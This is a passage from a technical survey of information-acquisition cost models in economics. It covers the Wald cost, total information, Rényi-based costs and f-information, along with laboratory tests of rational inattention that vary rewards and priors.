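The two constants of integration add a linear function of p, which doesn't affect the cost because posteriors average to the prior. So every solution of the equation gives the same cost.

The potential for mutual information has the second derivative 1/[p(1 − p)]. To generate mutual information, the tiny experiment would need a direct cost of ½p(1 − p)J, which depends on the prior. It is 0.0002 at a prior of 1/2 and 0.000072 at a prior of 0.9. No smooth prior-invariant direct cost generates mutual information, whatever the number of states. Dropping the smoothness assumption doesn't change this, because Denti and colleagues prove without it that a prior-invariant direct cost can't generate any bounded UPS cost except zero.

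### What the Wald cost measures

The Wald cost has a simple form in terms of experiments. Its potential is α times the expected log odds in favour of the true state, for someone with belief p. Since the two KL divergences measure how far an experiment raises those log odds in each state, the cost is

α[p D(P₁‖P₂) + (1 − p) D(P₂‖P₁)].

The needle from the previous section illustrates why the Wald cost is a natural cost of sampling. With σ = 1, the log odds move towards the truth at an average rate of 2 per unit of time, in either state and at any belief. To reproduce the running experiment, the person must watch until the log odds have moved by an average of 0.368 in state 1, which takes 0.184 units of time on average, or 0.511 in state 2, which takes 0.255. If each unit of time costs a fixed amount, the expected total is the Wald cost. Morris and Strack derived it this way for a person whose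 only choice is when to stop watching.

With α = 1, the running experiment has a Wald cost of 0.439 at a prior of 1/2 on state 1, 0.382 at 0.9 and 0.369 at 0.99. The cost falls slightly as the person becomes surer of state 1, because the evidence takes less time to collect in that state. It levels off at 0.368, whereas mutual information falls to zero. As the person becomes surer of state 2, the Wald cost rises towards 0.511.

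Zhong wrote the same quantity in another way in 2020. With α = 1, it is twice the mutual information plus the KL divergences of the overall signal distribution Q from the distribution in each state:

2I + D(Q‖P₁) + D(Q‖P₂).

The last two terms have no prior weights, although Q depends on the prior. The table shows the two parts for the running experiment.

| Prior on state 1 | Twice the mutual information | Unweighted divergences | Wald cost |
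|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.236 | 0.439 |
| 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.296 | 0.382 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.359 | 0.369 |

At a prior of 0.99, Q is almost the same as P₁, so the first divergence is close to zero. The second is close to D(P₁‖P₂), and it doesn't shrink because it has no prior weight. It accounts for nearly all the cost of collecting evidence when the person is already almost certain.

### How high the one-step price must be

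So far the derivation has used only the prices of tiny experiments. The direct cost must also make it worthwhile to learn in tiny steps, because otherwise the person will sometimes learn in a single large one. Since the price of one step doesn't depend on the prior and the cost of tiny steps does, the condition has to hold at every prior. The Wald cost is a weighted average of the two divergences, so its highest value over all priors is the larger of the two. The condition is therefore

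C(P) ≥ α max{D(P₁‖P₂), D(P₂‖P₁)}

for every experiment P. With α = 1, the running experiment must cost at least 0.511 in one step.

The full theorem of Bloedel and Zhong covers any non-zero, prior-invariant direct cost that is smooth for tiny experiments, meaning that a quadratic function of the change in beliefs approximates the cost equally well however many signals there are. The indirect cost both is UPS and assigns every tiny experiment at least some fixed multiple of the variance it produces if and only if there are exactly two states and the inequality above holds for some positive α. The indirect cost is then the Wald cost with that α.

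Many price lists therefore lead to the same expected bill for a customer who learns gradually. A firm could charge the larger divergence for each experiment, or ten times as much for large experiments, as long as it charged ½αJ for tiny ones. For the running experiment, the gradual learner's expected bill is 0.439 at a prior of 1/2, while learning in one step would cost at least 0.511.

Denti and colleagues reach the same lower bound by a different route. They prove that if some list of fixed prices generates a cost through sequences of experiments, then setting each experiment's price at the highest value of that cost over all priors also generates it. No other list that generates the cost has a lower price for any experiment. For the Wald cost, this lowest list sets each price at α times the larger divergence. Their result doesn't identify which costs have such a price list, but it requires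 no smoothness assumption.

The inequality excludes some familiar prior-invariant costs. Take the LLR cost with both coefficients equal to 1. A tiny experiment costs about J, so α is 2, and the inequality requires the running experiment to cost at least 1.022 in one step. It costs 0.879. The better strategy therefore depends on the prior. At a prior of 0.9, tiny steps cost 0.765 in total, less than the single step. At a prior of 0.1, they cost 0.993, more than the single step. So the indirect cost is lower than the Wald cost at some priors, and it isn't UPS.

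Every bounded prior-invariant cost also fails, including mutual information at a fixed reference belief. The Wald cost of interviewing a thousand customers is a thousand times that of one interview, so with enough interviews it exceeds any fixed bound.

This creates a difficulty for Zhong's original proposition. The 2020 draft considers only bounded direct costs but requires them to stay above a quantity that has no upper bound, so no cost satisfies the conditions as literally stated. The 2021 theorem avoids the problem by requiring a finite cost only for experiments whose likelihood ratios are bounded, where the bound can differ between experiments.

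### Why three states are too many

Consider a doctor who must decide between two viral infections and a bacterial one, all equally likely. One test costs 1 and shows whether the infection is bacterial. Another costs 10 and shows which virus it is, but gives a random result if the infection is bacterial. The doctor can identify the infection by starting with either test. Running the bacterial test first costs 1 + (2/3) × 10 = 7.67 on average, because the doctor can skip the virus test a third of the time. Starting with the virus test costs 11, because the doctor always needs the bacterial test as well.

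Under a UPS cost, both orders would have the same total cost, but with fixed prices they don't. Splitting the two tests into tiny steps doesn't remove the difference, because each step of the virus test costs the same whether or not a virus is likely. This problem can't arise with two states, because tiny experiments then differ only in strength.

Every smooth prior-invariant cost has this defect with three or more states. With three states, each pair of states adds a term to the cost of a tiny experiment, equal to a fixed weight w_ij times the squared difference between the two states' signal probabilities, scaled as in J. For these local costs to generate a UPS cost, they must come from the second derivatives of one potential φ(p₁, p₂), with p₃ = 1 − p₁ − p₂. These derivatives constrain each other, because differentiating ∂²φ/∂p₁∂p₂ with respect to p₁ must give the same result as differentiating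 ∂²φ/∂p₁² with respect to p₂.

Zhong works out what this means when the weights are constant. At every belief, they must satisfy

w₁₂p₃² + w₂₃p₁² = w₁₃(p₁ + p₃)p₂.

If all three weights equal 1, both sides are 2/9 when the states are equally likely, but at the belief (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) the left side is 0.3125 and the right side is 0.1875. The two sides are equal at every belief only if all the weights are zero. As p₂ approaches zero, the right side does too, so the left side must also approach zero however the remaining probability is divided between states 1 and 3. This makes w₁₂ and w₂₃ zero, and then w₁₃ must be zero too, so all tiny experiments would have zero cost.

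According to Bloedel and Zhong, the failure remains even if people can learn only by letting their beliefs diffuse, so it doesn't come from giving them too many ways to learn. The indirect cost also differs from a UPS cost by more than a few irregularities. In some cases, learning in two steps costs strictly more than learning in one, even with the best plan for each step. Since every smooth indirect cost is UPS, this one can't be smooth. A modeller who wants fixed prices and more than two states therefore has to give up the UPS form, and with it the potential that stays the same at every prior.

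Morris and Strack's formula for the needle with several states may seem to be an exception. If the needle moves at speed m_i in state i and watching has a constant price, the expected cost of reaching a set of final beliefs is proportional to the average change in

Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/p(j)] / [(n − 1)(m_i − m_j)²],

where n is the number of states and the sum is over ordered pairs. This has the UPS form, but the needle can reach only a few of the possible posterior distributions, as the previous section explained. Within that limited set, the formula isn't even unique. In any given state, each pair of log odds measures the same elapsed time, so we could put all the weight on one pair per state and get the same total. The different versions disagree only about distributions that the needle can't reach.

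Because of these limits, the two uniqueness theorems never apply to the same problem and so do not conflict. Bloedel and Zhong's theorem that compression invariance singles out mutual information requires at least three states, while the theorem about the Wald cost requires exactly two.

### Yes/no questions

Asking yes/no questions at a fixed cost each is also a prior-invariant technology, and Shannon's coding theory relates the number of questions to entropy. Bloedel and Zhong describe mutual information as approximately the indirect cost when every bit costs the same. This is consistent with the theorem because the approximation can be poor for a single problem and the cost of a question isn't smooth.

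The approximation is worst when one state is very likely. Suppose the candidate is left-leaning with probability 0.98, and centrist or right-leaning with probability 0.01 each. The best plan is to ask "Is the candidate left-leaning?" and, if the answer is no, ask one more question. This takes 1.02 questions on average, while the entropy is 0.161 bits. As the probability of "left-leaning" rises further, the entropy falls towards zero, but the person still has to ask one question to be certain. With two states, one question reveals the state, just as the paid informant does, so the number of questions doesn't depend on the prior.

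The earlier experiment, which produces s with probability 0.51 in state 1 and 0.49 in state 2, shows why the price isn't smooth. A person can reproduce it by asking about the state with probability 0.02 and otherwise tossing a coin. If the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.495, the strength J falls to a quarter, but the person still needs half as many questions. The price is therefore proportional to the square root of J. Dividing the same learning into four times as many steps doubles the total number of questions, so the total grows without bound as the steps shrink. Someone with a smooth direct cost arrives at the Wald cost by learning in tiny steps, which is the worst way to use questions.

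### Producing information in bulk

Many sources of information offer only one kind of observation, such as a customer interview or a label for an image. Li and Liu ask what it costs to produce other experiments from such a source on a large scale. A producer buys observations at a price of c each, can stop at any time, and must deliver many copies of a target experiment. Unlike in Shannon's coding problem, all the copies concern the same unknown state, and they are independent of one another given that state. The large-scale unit cost is the limit of the expected cost per copy as the number of copies grows.

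Write I_ij(P) for the KL divergence of the signal distribution in state i from the one in state j under experiment P. If the source is E, the target is H and the prior on state i is π(i), the theorem gives a unit cost of

c Σ π(i) max I_ij(H)/I_ij(E),

where the sum is over states i and the maximum is over the other states j.

One half of the proof derives a lower limit by counting evidence. If state i is true, m copies of the target contain m × I_ij(H) units of evidence against state j on average, and each observation supplies I_ij(E) units. The producer therefore needs at least m × I_ij(H)/I_ij(E) observations on average. This holds for every j, so the largest of these ratios is the lower limit, even for a single copy.

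The other half shows that a producer can approach the limit when the order is large. Li and Liu prove that when one source reproduces the output of stopping another, the number of observations exceeds the ratio above by an amount that grows only with the square root of the scale. For m copies, the excess per copy shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

With two states there is only one alternative to the truth, so the maximum disappears and the cost is a weighted sum of the two divergences. Suppose the source is the crowd from the earlier example, whose labels each supply 0.549 nats in either state. Dividing the Wald cost by 0.549 gives the number of labels that one copy of the running experiment takes, which is 0.800 at a prior of 1/2, 0.696 at 0.9 and 0.673 at 0.99.

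Most sources don't lead to the Wald cost. If the source is the running experiment and the target is a crowd label, one copy of the label takes 0.549/0.368 = 1.49 observations in state 1 and 0.549/0.511 = 1.08 in state 2. The average over the two states is 1.28 at a prior of 1/2 and 1.45 at a prior of 0.9 on state 1. An interview supplies more evidence in state 2, so a unit of evidence takes fewer interviews there. For tiny experiments, both divergences are approximately ½J, so fixed prices make evidence equally expensive in both states, which is why the coefficients of the Wald cost are equal. A source that comes only in large pieces can make evidence cheaper in one state, and Bloedel and Zhong's theorem doesn't cover such a source because its price isn't smooth.

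With three or more states, the maximum can create savings from producing two products together, which Li and Liu call economies of scope. Suppose a journalist reads speeches by the candidate, and each speech by a centrist supplies 0.1 nats of evidence against "left-leaning" and 0.1 against "right-leaning". One client wants reports that carry 0.1 nats against "left-leaning" if the candidate is a centrist and do not help distinguish a centrist from a right-leaning candidate. Another wants the same with "left-leaning" and "right-leaning" swapped. If the candidate is a centrist, each report alone takes one speech, but one speech also supplies enough evidence for both. The savings arise when the hardest alternative to exclude differs between the two products, so that each leaves surplus evidence that the other can use.

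A cost with economies of scope can't have constant marginal cost, even though the producer buys observations at a constant price. It also isn't smooth, because it has a kink where the maximum switches from one alternative to another. Li and Liu also prove the converse, that any sum over states of the largest weighted divergence, with positive weights, is the large-scale unit cost for some source and some prior. These functions belong to the wider family of "Max-KL" costs, which Bordoli and Iijima characterised in 2025. With three or more states they are generally not posterior-separable, because a maximum of several posterior-separable costs doesn't assign a separate price to each belief.

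## Total information and costs outside the posterior-separable class, 2020 to 2026

With three or more states, no smooth list of fixed prices leads to a uniformly posterior-separable (UPS) cost. The formula of the Wald cost still extends to any number of states, provided the price of a step may change with the person's belief. Bloedel and Zhong call the extended cost total information and define it as

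C(P | π) = Σ π(i) γ_ij D(P_i‖P_j),

where the sum is over ordered pairs of different states and the coefficients γ_ij are non-negative numbers that do not depend on the prior. If state i is true, the experiment supplies D(P_i‖P_j) nats of evidence against state j on average, and each nat costs γ_ij. Total information is the expected bill. The Wald cost is the case with two states and equal coefficients.

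Suppose evidence against state 1 costs 2 per nat and evidence against state 2 costs 1. The running experiment, with signal probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, then costs 0.695 at a prior of 1/2 and 0.433 at a prior of 0.9 on state 1.

The potential is

φ(p) = Σ γ_ij p(i) ln[p(i)/p(j)].

As with the Wald cost, the formula above equals the average of φ over the posteriors minus φ at the prior, so total information is UPS. Each term involves only two states, so, as Bloedel and Zhong point out, total information is one of Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood-based costs, with every pair of states as a neighbourhood.

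If the states are n possible temperatures, a single constant can replace the separate coefficients, as it did for the LLR cost. With γ_ij = 1/[(n − 1)(i − j)²], a thermometer reading with a standard normal error has the same cost for every prior and every n. The divergence between the distributions of readings at temperatures i and j is (i − j)²/2, so each of the n − 1 other temperatures adds 1/[2(n − 1)] to the cost, for a total of 1/2 in every state.

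### Why no other cost qualifies

Constant marginal cost here means that, at any fixed prior, running two conditionally independent experiments costs the sum of their separate costs. Bloedel and Zhong prove that total information is the only sequential learning-proof cost with this property, under a technical condition that lets the cost extend to some experiments with unbounded likelihood ratios.

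Their proof starts by applying the theorem of Pomatto and colleagues to each prior separately. Every sequential learning-proof cost is already proportional to an experiment's chance of success. If marginal cost is also constant, the cost at each prior π is a sum Σ β_ij(π) D(P_i‖P_j), but at this stage the coefficients can depend on the prior in any way.

Now consider a person who runs an experiment P and then, only if signal s appears, a second experiment Y. Bought in one step, the addition of Y supplies P(s|i) D(Y_i‖Y_j) extra nats against j in state i, at β_ij(π) each. Bought in two steps, Y costs β_ij(p) D(Y_i‖Y_j), where p is the belief after s, and the person needs it with probability Q(s). Two steps can't cost less than one. If we choose Y so that nearly all its evidence is against j in state i, this means

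β_ij(π) P(s|i) ≤ Q(s) β_ij(p).

By Bayes' rule, P(s|i)/Q(s) is p(i)/π(i), so β_ij(π)/π(i) is at most β_ij(p)/p(i). For any two beliefs that give every state positive probability, some signal leads from the first to the second and another leads back. The inequality therefore holds in both directions, so β_ij(p)/p(i) equals the same constant, γ_ij, at every such belief.

The log-likelihood-ratio (LLR) cost fails this test because its coefficients are the same at every prior. In effect, it adds up the costs for all the states, although only one of them can be true, so the firm that wants a second interview only after a "yes" could save money by waiting for the first answer. Under total information with coefficients of 1, and the same prior of 0.1 on state 1, the second interview adds 0.263 to the cost whether or not the firm waits.

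A person with an LLR direct cost will therefore learn in steps, and the resulting indirect cost no longer has constant marginal cost. Denti and colleagues showed that a cost that comes from fixed prices is concave in the prior, so an experiment costs no more on average after a signal than before it. Running two independent experiments one after the other therefore costs at most the sum of their costs at the original prior. Marginal cost is thus constant or falling, and by the theorem it is constant only for total information. Total information costs are UPS and the indirect LLR cost is not, so its marginal cost must sometimes fall.

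Among direct costs that have constant marginal cost and are proportional to the chance of success, only total information itself generates total information. The lowest list of fixed prices that generates the Wald cost prices each experiment at the larger of its two divergences. This list gives a discount on experiments bought together, so the running experiment and its mirror image cost 0.511 each but 0.879 together. The discount disappears once the person minimises over sequences of steps. At a prior of 1/2, the two experiments then cost 0.439 each and 0.879 together.

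### One cost for producing information and another for processing it

In the 2021 version of their paper, Bloedel and Zhong propose total information as the ideal cost of producing information and mutual information as the ideal cost of processing it. They argue that the cost of producing information should depend only on the information, not on how a firm organises its collection. For example, a pollster can interview people one after another, or send out two interviewers at once who don't know each other's results. Under total information, both arrangements cost the same as collecting all the answers in one step. Under mutual information at a prior of 1/2, two interviews in succession cost 0.186, while two interviewers who each start from the prior cost 0.203.

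The case for mutual information is that a reader should be able to merge states when the differences between them don't matter. The theorems show that a modeller can't have both properties, at least with three or more states and a bounded cost, so the proposal assigns one property to each activity.

The argument for constant marginal cost, the first half of the proposal, appeals to physical production, such as interviews at a fixed price each. Yet with three or more states, no smooth list of fixed prices generates total information. A modeller who uses it must therefore suppose that the price of a single step varies with the belief of whoever commissions it, which was the original complaint about the drug trial. The variation is milder here, because the cost stays between the lowest and highest bill across the states.

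Li and Liu study a producer who pays a fixed price per observation, and this producer's cost isn't total information either. Their formula takes the largest weighted divergence in each state, while total information takes the sum. The formula passes the two-step test because the largest of several sums is never more than the sum of the largest terms, but with three or more states its economies of scope rule out constant marginal cost. Bloedel and Zhong also find that sufficiently flexible learning generally leads to falling marginal cost, with total information as the exception.

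Total information shares the LLR cost's difficulty with conclusive evidence. It also has no known counterpart to the logit rule. Bloedel and colleagues attribute this second limitation to a function needed to solve the choice problem, which, as far as they know, has no simple closed form for total information.

Bloedel and Zhong no longer mention the division between producing and processing information in the abstract of their November 2025 revision. They offer two new indirect costs that balance the tradeoffs between modelling assumptions.

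### Savings from balance

Total information, mutual information and the LLR cost are all posterior-separable, so a half-and-half mixture of two experiments costs exactly the average of the two. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, instead draw on the theory of production, where making 1,000 units of each of two goods may cost less than making 2,000 units of either one. They look for costs on experiments that are similarly lower for balanced combinations, using three axioms besides Blackwell monotonicity.

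Mixture convexity is the version for experiments of the weak convexity axiom that choices cannot refute. Sub-additivity requires two independent experiments together to cost at most the sum of their separate costs. Identity additivity requires k independent copies of an experiment to cost exactly k times as much as one, since identical experiments offer no variety to justify a discount. Together, sub-additivity and identity additivity imply that if two experiments cost the same, one of each costs no more than two of either.

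The larger of the two divergences, which generates the Wald cost, satisfies all of this. Two runs of the running experiment cost 1.022, and so do two runs of its mirror image, but one run of each costs 0.879. Tossing a coin to choose which one to run costs 0.439, less than the 0.511 that each costs alone.

The theorem expresses every such cost through Rényi divergences. Choose non-negative exponents α_i, one for each state, that add up to 1, with the largest, α_max, below 1. The divergence is

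D_α(P) = −[1/(1 − α_max)] ln Σ_s Π_i P(s|i)^α_i.

For the running experiment it is 0.223 with exponents of 1/2 and 1/2, and 0.345 with 0.9 and 0.1. As the first exponent approaches 1, it approaches D(P₁‖P₂), which is 0.368. KL divergences are therefore limiting cases. A cost satisfies the four axioms exactly when it has the form

C(P) = max over m in M of ∫ D dm,

where each m is a way of weighting the Rényi and KL divergences and M is a compact set of such weightings. In words, each experiment costs whatever the most expensive weighting in the set gives.

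Much of the proof rests on a theorem about large samples by Farooq, Fritz, Haapasalo and Tomamichel. If one experiment has a higher divergence than another for every choice of exponents, including negative ones, then enough copies of the first Blackwell-dominate the same number of copies of the second. By monotonicity and identity additivity, the first experiment must cost at least as much as the second, so the cost depends on an experiment only through its divergences. Sub-additivity makes the cost a maximum of weighted sums of these divergences, much as a convex function is the maximum of its tangents.

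Mixture convexity then rules out the divergences with negative exponents. With exponents of 2 and −1, for example, the running experiment would cost 0.495, while a version that works half the time would cost 0.278, more than half as much.

Two smaller families each isolate one way in which these costs depart from posterior separability. If the cost must also be proportional to the chance of success, only KL divergences remain, and the cost is a Max-KL cost, the maximum of several LLR costs. If mixing must instead preserve the ranking of experiments by cost, the cost is either a multiple of one Rényi divergence or an LLR cost. A single Rényi divergence is a convex, increasing function of a posterior-separable cost. With exponents of 1/2, the posterior-separable cost is x = 1 − Σ √(P₁(s)P₂(s)), and the divergence is −2 ln(1 − x).

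These more general costs don't assign a separate cost to each belief, so the method of the highest chord doesn't apply directly. They are also hard to reconcile with sequential learning. Under a single Rényi divergence, a person can lower the cost of an experiment by repeating an unreliable version of it. Max-KL costs avoid this problem, but a second one affects them too. The previous section's argument that no prior-invariant indirect cost has constant marginal cost used only the fact that two runs of the same experiment cost twice as much as one. Identity additivity requires the same thing, so no prior-invariant cost in Bordoli and Iijima's class, except zero, stays the same once sequential learning is allowed. Either Bordoli and Iijima's costs apply to a single step of learning, or the parameters must vary with the prior, as in Li and Liu's formula.

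### f-information

Bloedel and colleagues generalise the description of mutual information as an average distance from the closest single distribution over signals. Let f be a non-negative convex function of one number per state that is zero when all the numbers are 1. The f-information of an experiment is

I_f(P, π) = min over α of Σ_s α(s) f(P(s|1)/α(s), …, P(s|n)/α(s)),

where α ranges over distributions over signals. The minimising α, the f-mean, plays the part of a mean, and the cost plays the part of a variance. The function f may change with the prior.

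The minimum matters because, if the modeller fixed α in advance, an uninformative experiment with a different signal distribution would have a positive cost. With the minimum, the cost is always Blackwell monotone, convex and zero for uninformative experiments.

Mutual information results from f(x) = Σ π(θ)[x(θ) ln x(θ) − x(θ) + 1], and its f-mean is the overall signal distribution Q. Changing f can change the f-mean. With f(x) = ½ Σ π(θ)[x(θ) − 1]² and a prior of 1/2, the f-mean of the running experiment gives s probability 0.669 instead of 0.7, and the experiment costs 0.092.

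Every posterior-separable cost is also a case of f-information, where f(x) is the cost of the belief π(θ)x(θ) if these numbers add up to 1, and infinity otherwise. α must then equal Q, because otherwise some ratio would not correspond to a belief. With α equal to Q, the sum is the average cost of the posteriors.

To find the best choices, let x_a(θ) = P(a|θ)/α(a) for each action a. For a given α, the person maximises

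Σ_a α(a) [Σ_θ π(θ) u(a,θ) x_a(θ) − f(x_a)],

subject to the choice probabilities adding up to 1 in each state. With a multiplier λ(θ) for each state, the problem separates into one problem for each action: choose x_a to maximise Σ_θ [π(θ)u(a,θ) − λ(θ)] x_a(θ) − f(x_a). The highest value is the convex conjugate f*, evaluated at π(θ)u(a,θ) − λ(θ). It is to f what a competitive firm's profit function is to its cost function. Just as the slope of the profit function gives the firm's output, the slope of f* gives the solution:

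P(a|θ) = α(a) ∂f*/∂x(θ), evaluated at πu(a) − λ.

The main theorem assumes that f is strictly convex on the relevant part of its domain and grows faster than linearly. Under these assumptions, a choice rule is optimal if and only if it has this form for some α and λ that solve a smaller problem, a maximum over α of a minimum over λ. For mutual information, the slope is an exponential function and the rule is logit.

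The quadratic f above replaces the exponential with a linear function truncated at zero. In the matching problem with two equally likely states, a reward of w and a cost multiplier of κ, the probability of a correct guess is then ½ + w/(4κ), capped at 1. With κ = 1, a reward of 1 gives an accuracy of 0.75 and a reward of 2 gives an accuracy of 1, compared with 0.731 and 0.881 under logit.

Under a posterior-separable cost, some optimal plan always uses at most as many actions as there are states. Under f-information, the limit is one action higher. Bloedel and colleagues use this difference to prove that mutual information is the only posterior-separable case of Csiszár information, in which f is a sum over states of one convex function weighted by the prior. With at least three states, every other sufficiently smooth case has a decision problem whose only solution uses more actions than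 there are states.

Because f can change with the prior in any way, the theorem describes how a person behaves at one prior but doesn't restrict behaviour at other priors. Bloedel and colleagues have not yet characterised the choice data that f-information as a whole can explain. If all actions look alike before any learning, Csiszár information predicts the same choices as additive perturbed utility, a model without learning in which a person knows the payoffs but bears a cost for making choices too predictable.

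### A family with one parameter

Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, studies a family within Csiszár information that has one extra parameter, also written α. Let r = (1 − α)/2. Except when r is 0 or 1, the cost has the closed form

I_α = [1 − Z^r]/[r(1 − r)], where Z = Σ_s [Σ_θ π(θ)P(s|θ)^r]^(1/r).

When α is 1 or more, only signals that can appear in every state count towards Z. Mutual information is the case α = −1. At α = 1 the cost becomes −ln Σ_s Π_θ P(s|θ)^π(θ), which is a multiple of Bordoli and Iijima's divergence with the prior probabilities as exponents. Bloedel and colleagues know of no simple general connection between f-information and Rényi-based costs, but the two families overlap at α = 1.

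The table shows how the parameter changes the cost at a prior of 1/2 in the running example.

| α | Running experiment | Learning the state for certain |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.092 | 0.500 |
| −1 (mutual information) | 0.102 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 0.107 | 1.172 |
| 1 | 0.112 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.118 | infinite |

The optimal choice probabilities have the logit form, with the exponential replaced by [1 + (1 − q)x]^(1/(1−q)), cut off at zero, where q = (3 + α)/2. Bloedel and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover α > −1, because f then grows only linearly, so Ui proves the result directly.

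The parameter α also affects which actions a person takes in each state. When α is below −1, they take an action in a state only if its payoff there exceeds a cutoff. When α is between −1 and 1, every action they consider has a positive probability of being taken in every state. When α is 1 or more, they take some actions in every state and any other action only in states where it is the best one.

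In Ui's example, three states are equally likely. Action a pays 2, 1 and −7 in states 1, 2 and 3, action b pays 1, 2 and −8, and action c pays 0 in every state. With α = 3 and a cost multiplier of 1, the person takes a or c with equal probability in state 1, b or c with equal probability in state 2, and always c in state 3. In state 1 they sometimes take c but never b, although b pays more.

The formula explains this pattern. Only c is possible in every state, so the cost depends only on how often the person takes c. The cost is half the average of 1/P(c|θ), minus a half, which comes to 1/3. How they divide the remaining probability doesn't affect the cost, so they put all of it on the best action.

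The comparison with posterior-separable costs uses the potential (Σ p(θ)^r − 1)/[r(r − 1)]. Economists have fitted this potential to experimental data, and it leads to a choice rule with the same function in place of the exponential. When r is negative, certainty is infinitely costly, so every action the person ever takes must have a positive probability in every state. The power family therefore can't reproduce the example, in which action a reveals state 1. This result doesn't extend to posterior-separable costs under which certainty has a finite cost, such as the variance cost, because they also allow a person to take an action in one state only.

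Ui's estimate of α from Dean and Neligh's experiment is about 3, far from the value for mutual information. A cost with this α is hard to reconcile with repeated learning. Learning the state for certain in one step is infinitely costly, but an experiment that reveals it half the time and otherwise produces a blank costs only 0.5, so repeating that experiment until it works costs 1 on average. For every member of the family except mutual information, an experiment that reveals the state half the time costs less than half as much as one that always reveals it, so no other member is an indirect cost. These other members fit a subject who gets one look at a screen better than one who can keep looking.

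### Six costs and six properties

In the table, "some" means that the property holds for certain members of a family, and "unknown" means that the theorems do not settle the question. Merging states is not a meaningful test for the Wald cost because that cost is defined only for two states. The Rényi-based costs are those that satisfy Bordoli and Iijima's axioms at each prior.

| Cost | Blackwell monotone | UPS | Prior-invariant | Generated by a prior-invariant direct cost | Compression-invariant | Constant marginal cost |
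|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wald | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Total information | Yes | Yes | No | Only as the Wald cost, if the direct cost is smooth; otherwise unknown | No | Yes |
| LLR | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rényi-based | Yes | Only total information | Yes, if the parameters are fixed | Not if the parameters are fixed; otherwise some (Wald), full extent unknown | Some (exponents equal to the prior) | Some (a single weighting) |
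| f-information | Yes | Some (includes every UPS cost) | Some (LLR) | Some (Wald), full extent unknown | Some (Csiszár information) | Some (total information, LLR) |

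## What the choice of cost changes in predicted behaviour

Mutual information and the Wald cost can predict exactly the same behaviour in one decision and different behaviour in another. The matching problem, in which a person names one of two states, shows where their predictions differ.

### Doubling the reward

The two states are equally likely, and the decision maker earns r for naming the true one and nothing otherwise. Both costs treat the states alike, so the best experiment leaves the decision maker equally confident in whichever state they name. This confidence, a, is also their accuracy, and they choose it to maximise ra minus the cost of reaching it.

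Under mutual information this cost is λ[ln 2 − H(a)], where H(a) is the entropy of a belief that gives one state probability a. Its derivative is λ times the log odds, L = ln[a/(1 − a)]. At the optimum the marginal cost equals the reward:

r = λL.

With λ = 0.5, raising the reward from 1 to 2 increases L from 2 to 4 and accuracy from 0.881 to 0.982.

Under the Wald cost, reaching accuracy a costs α(2a − 1)L. Differentiating this with respect to a gives the condition

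r = α(2L + e^L − e^(−L)).

At L = 2 the bracket is 11.25, so with α = 0.089 the person is as accurate as before when the reward is 1. For a reward of 2, the bracket must rise to 22.51, which happens at L = 2.83, an accuracy of 0.944.

| Reward | Accuracy, mutual information | Accuracy, Wald cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.944 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.974 |

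Under mutual information, each extra unit of reward adds the same amount to the log odds, so the error rate falls exponentially as the reward rises. Under the Wald cost, e^L dominates the bracket once errors are rare, so the odds of being right grow roughly in proportion to the reward, and doubling the reward about halves the error rate. With the Wald cost, the person needs a reward of 5.6 to be right 98.2 per cent of the time.

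Changing the prior at a reward of 1 would not reveal which cost the person has. Both costs are UPS, so at any prior between 0.119 and 0.881 the person ends with a belief of either 0.119 or 0.881, and outside that range they learn nothing. The two costs predict different behaviour only when the reward changes. For example, at a reward of 2 and a prior of 0.96, a person with a mutual information cost still investigates, but one with a Wald cost doesn't.

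### Rewards in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh ran this problem with students in New York. Each subject saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red, with both equally likely. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. The 52 subjects answered 50 questions at each of four rewards. They were paid in probability points, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning a $40 prize, because expected utility is linear in these points but need not be linear in dollars.

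The experiment tests the entropy formula itself, because accuracy at one reward determines λ, and λ determines accuracy at every other reward. For each model, the table uses the cost parameter that matches the subjects' average accuracy at a reward of 40 points. The predicted accuracies at other rewards follow from the two conditions above.

| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Mutual information | Wald cost |
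|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| 40 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 70 | 72.5% | 83% | 80% |
| 95 | 75% | 89% | 85% |

Both costs predict that people respond far more to rewards than they did, and the Wald cost does only a little better at high rewards. At low rewards the two fail equally, because under any smooth cost the marginal cost of the first bit of learning is close to zero, so predicted accuracy rises from one half in proportion to the reward. The subjects instead learned a fair amount for very small rewards and hardly any more as rewards grew. When the cost per nat is fitted separately at each reward level, it rises from about 7 points to about 86.

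Averaging across subjects can exaggerate this, because if some always guess and others always count, their combined accuracy hardly changes with the reward. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared pairs of rewards within subjects. In 66 of 221 comparisons, subjects responded significantly less to the reward than mutual information implies, and in 8 they responded more. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had already found subjects less responsive than the model implies.

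Two replacements fit the averages much better than mutual information. The first is generalised entropy, a family of potentials whose curvature grows like p^(−ρ) as the probability p of a state approaches zero. Entropy has ρ = 1, and near certainty the Wald potential curves like a member with ρ = 2. The estimated ρ is 13.4, so the cost of becoming surer rises much faster than under either of these potentials. The second replacement raises mutual information to a power, which Dean and Neligh estimate at 4.2. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the two score 56 and 55, against 379 for mutual information.

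The incentive experiment can't distinguish between these two replacements, although generalised entropy is uniformly posterior-separable (UPS) and a power of mutual information isn't even posterior-separable.

### Priors and the price of each belief

UPS costs with a strictly convex potential imply locally invariant posteriors, which Dean and Neligh tested by changing the prior. For $10, 54 subjects had to tell whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, when the probability of one state was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85. A subject's answers at 0.5 show how confident they become in that state before naming it. If a new prior exceeds this confidence, they should always name the likelier state without looking. Otherwise, they should keep looking and end with the same two beliefs as at 0.5.

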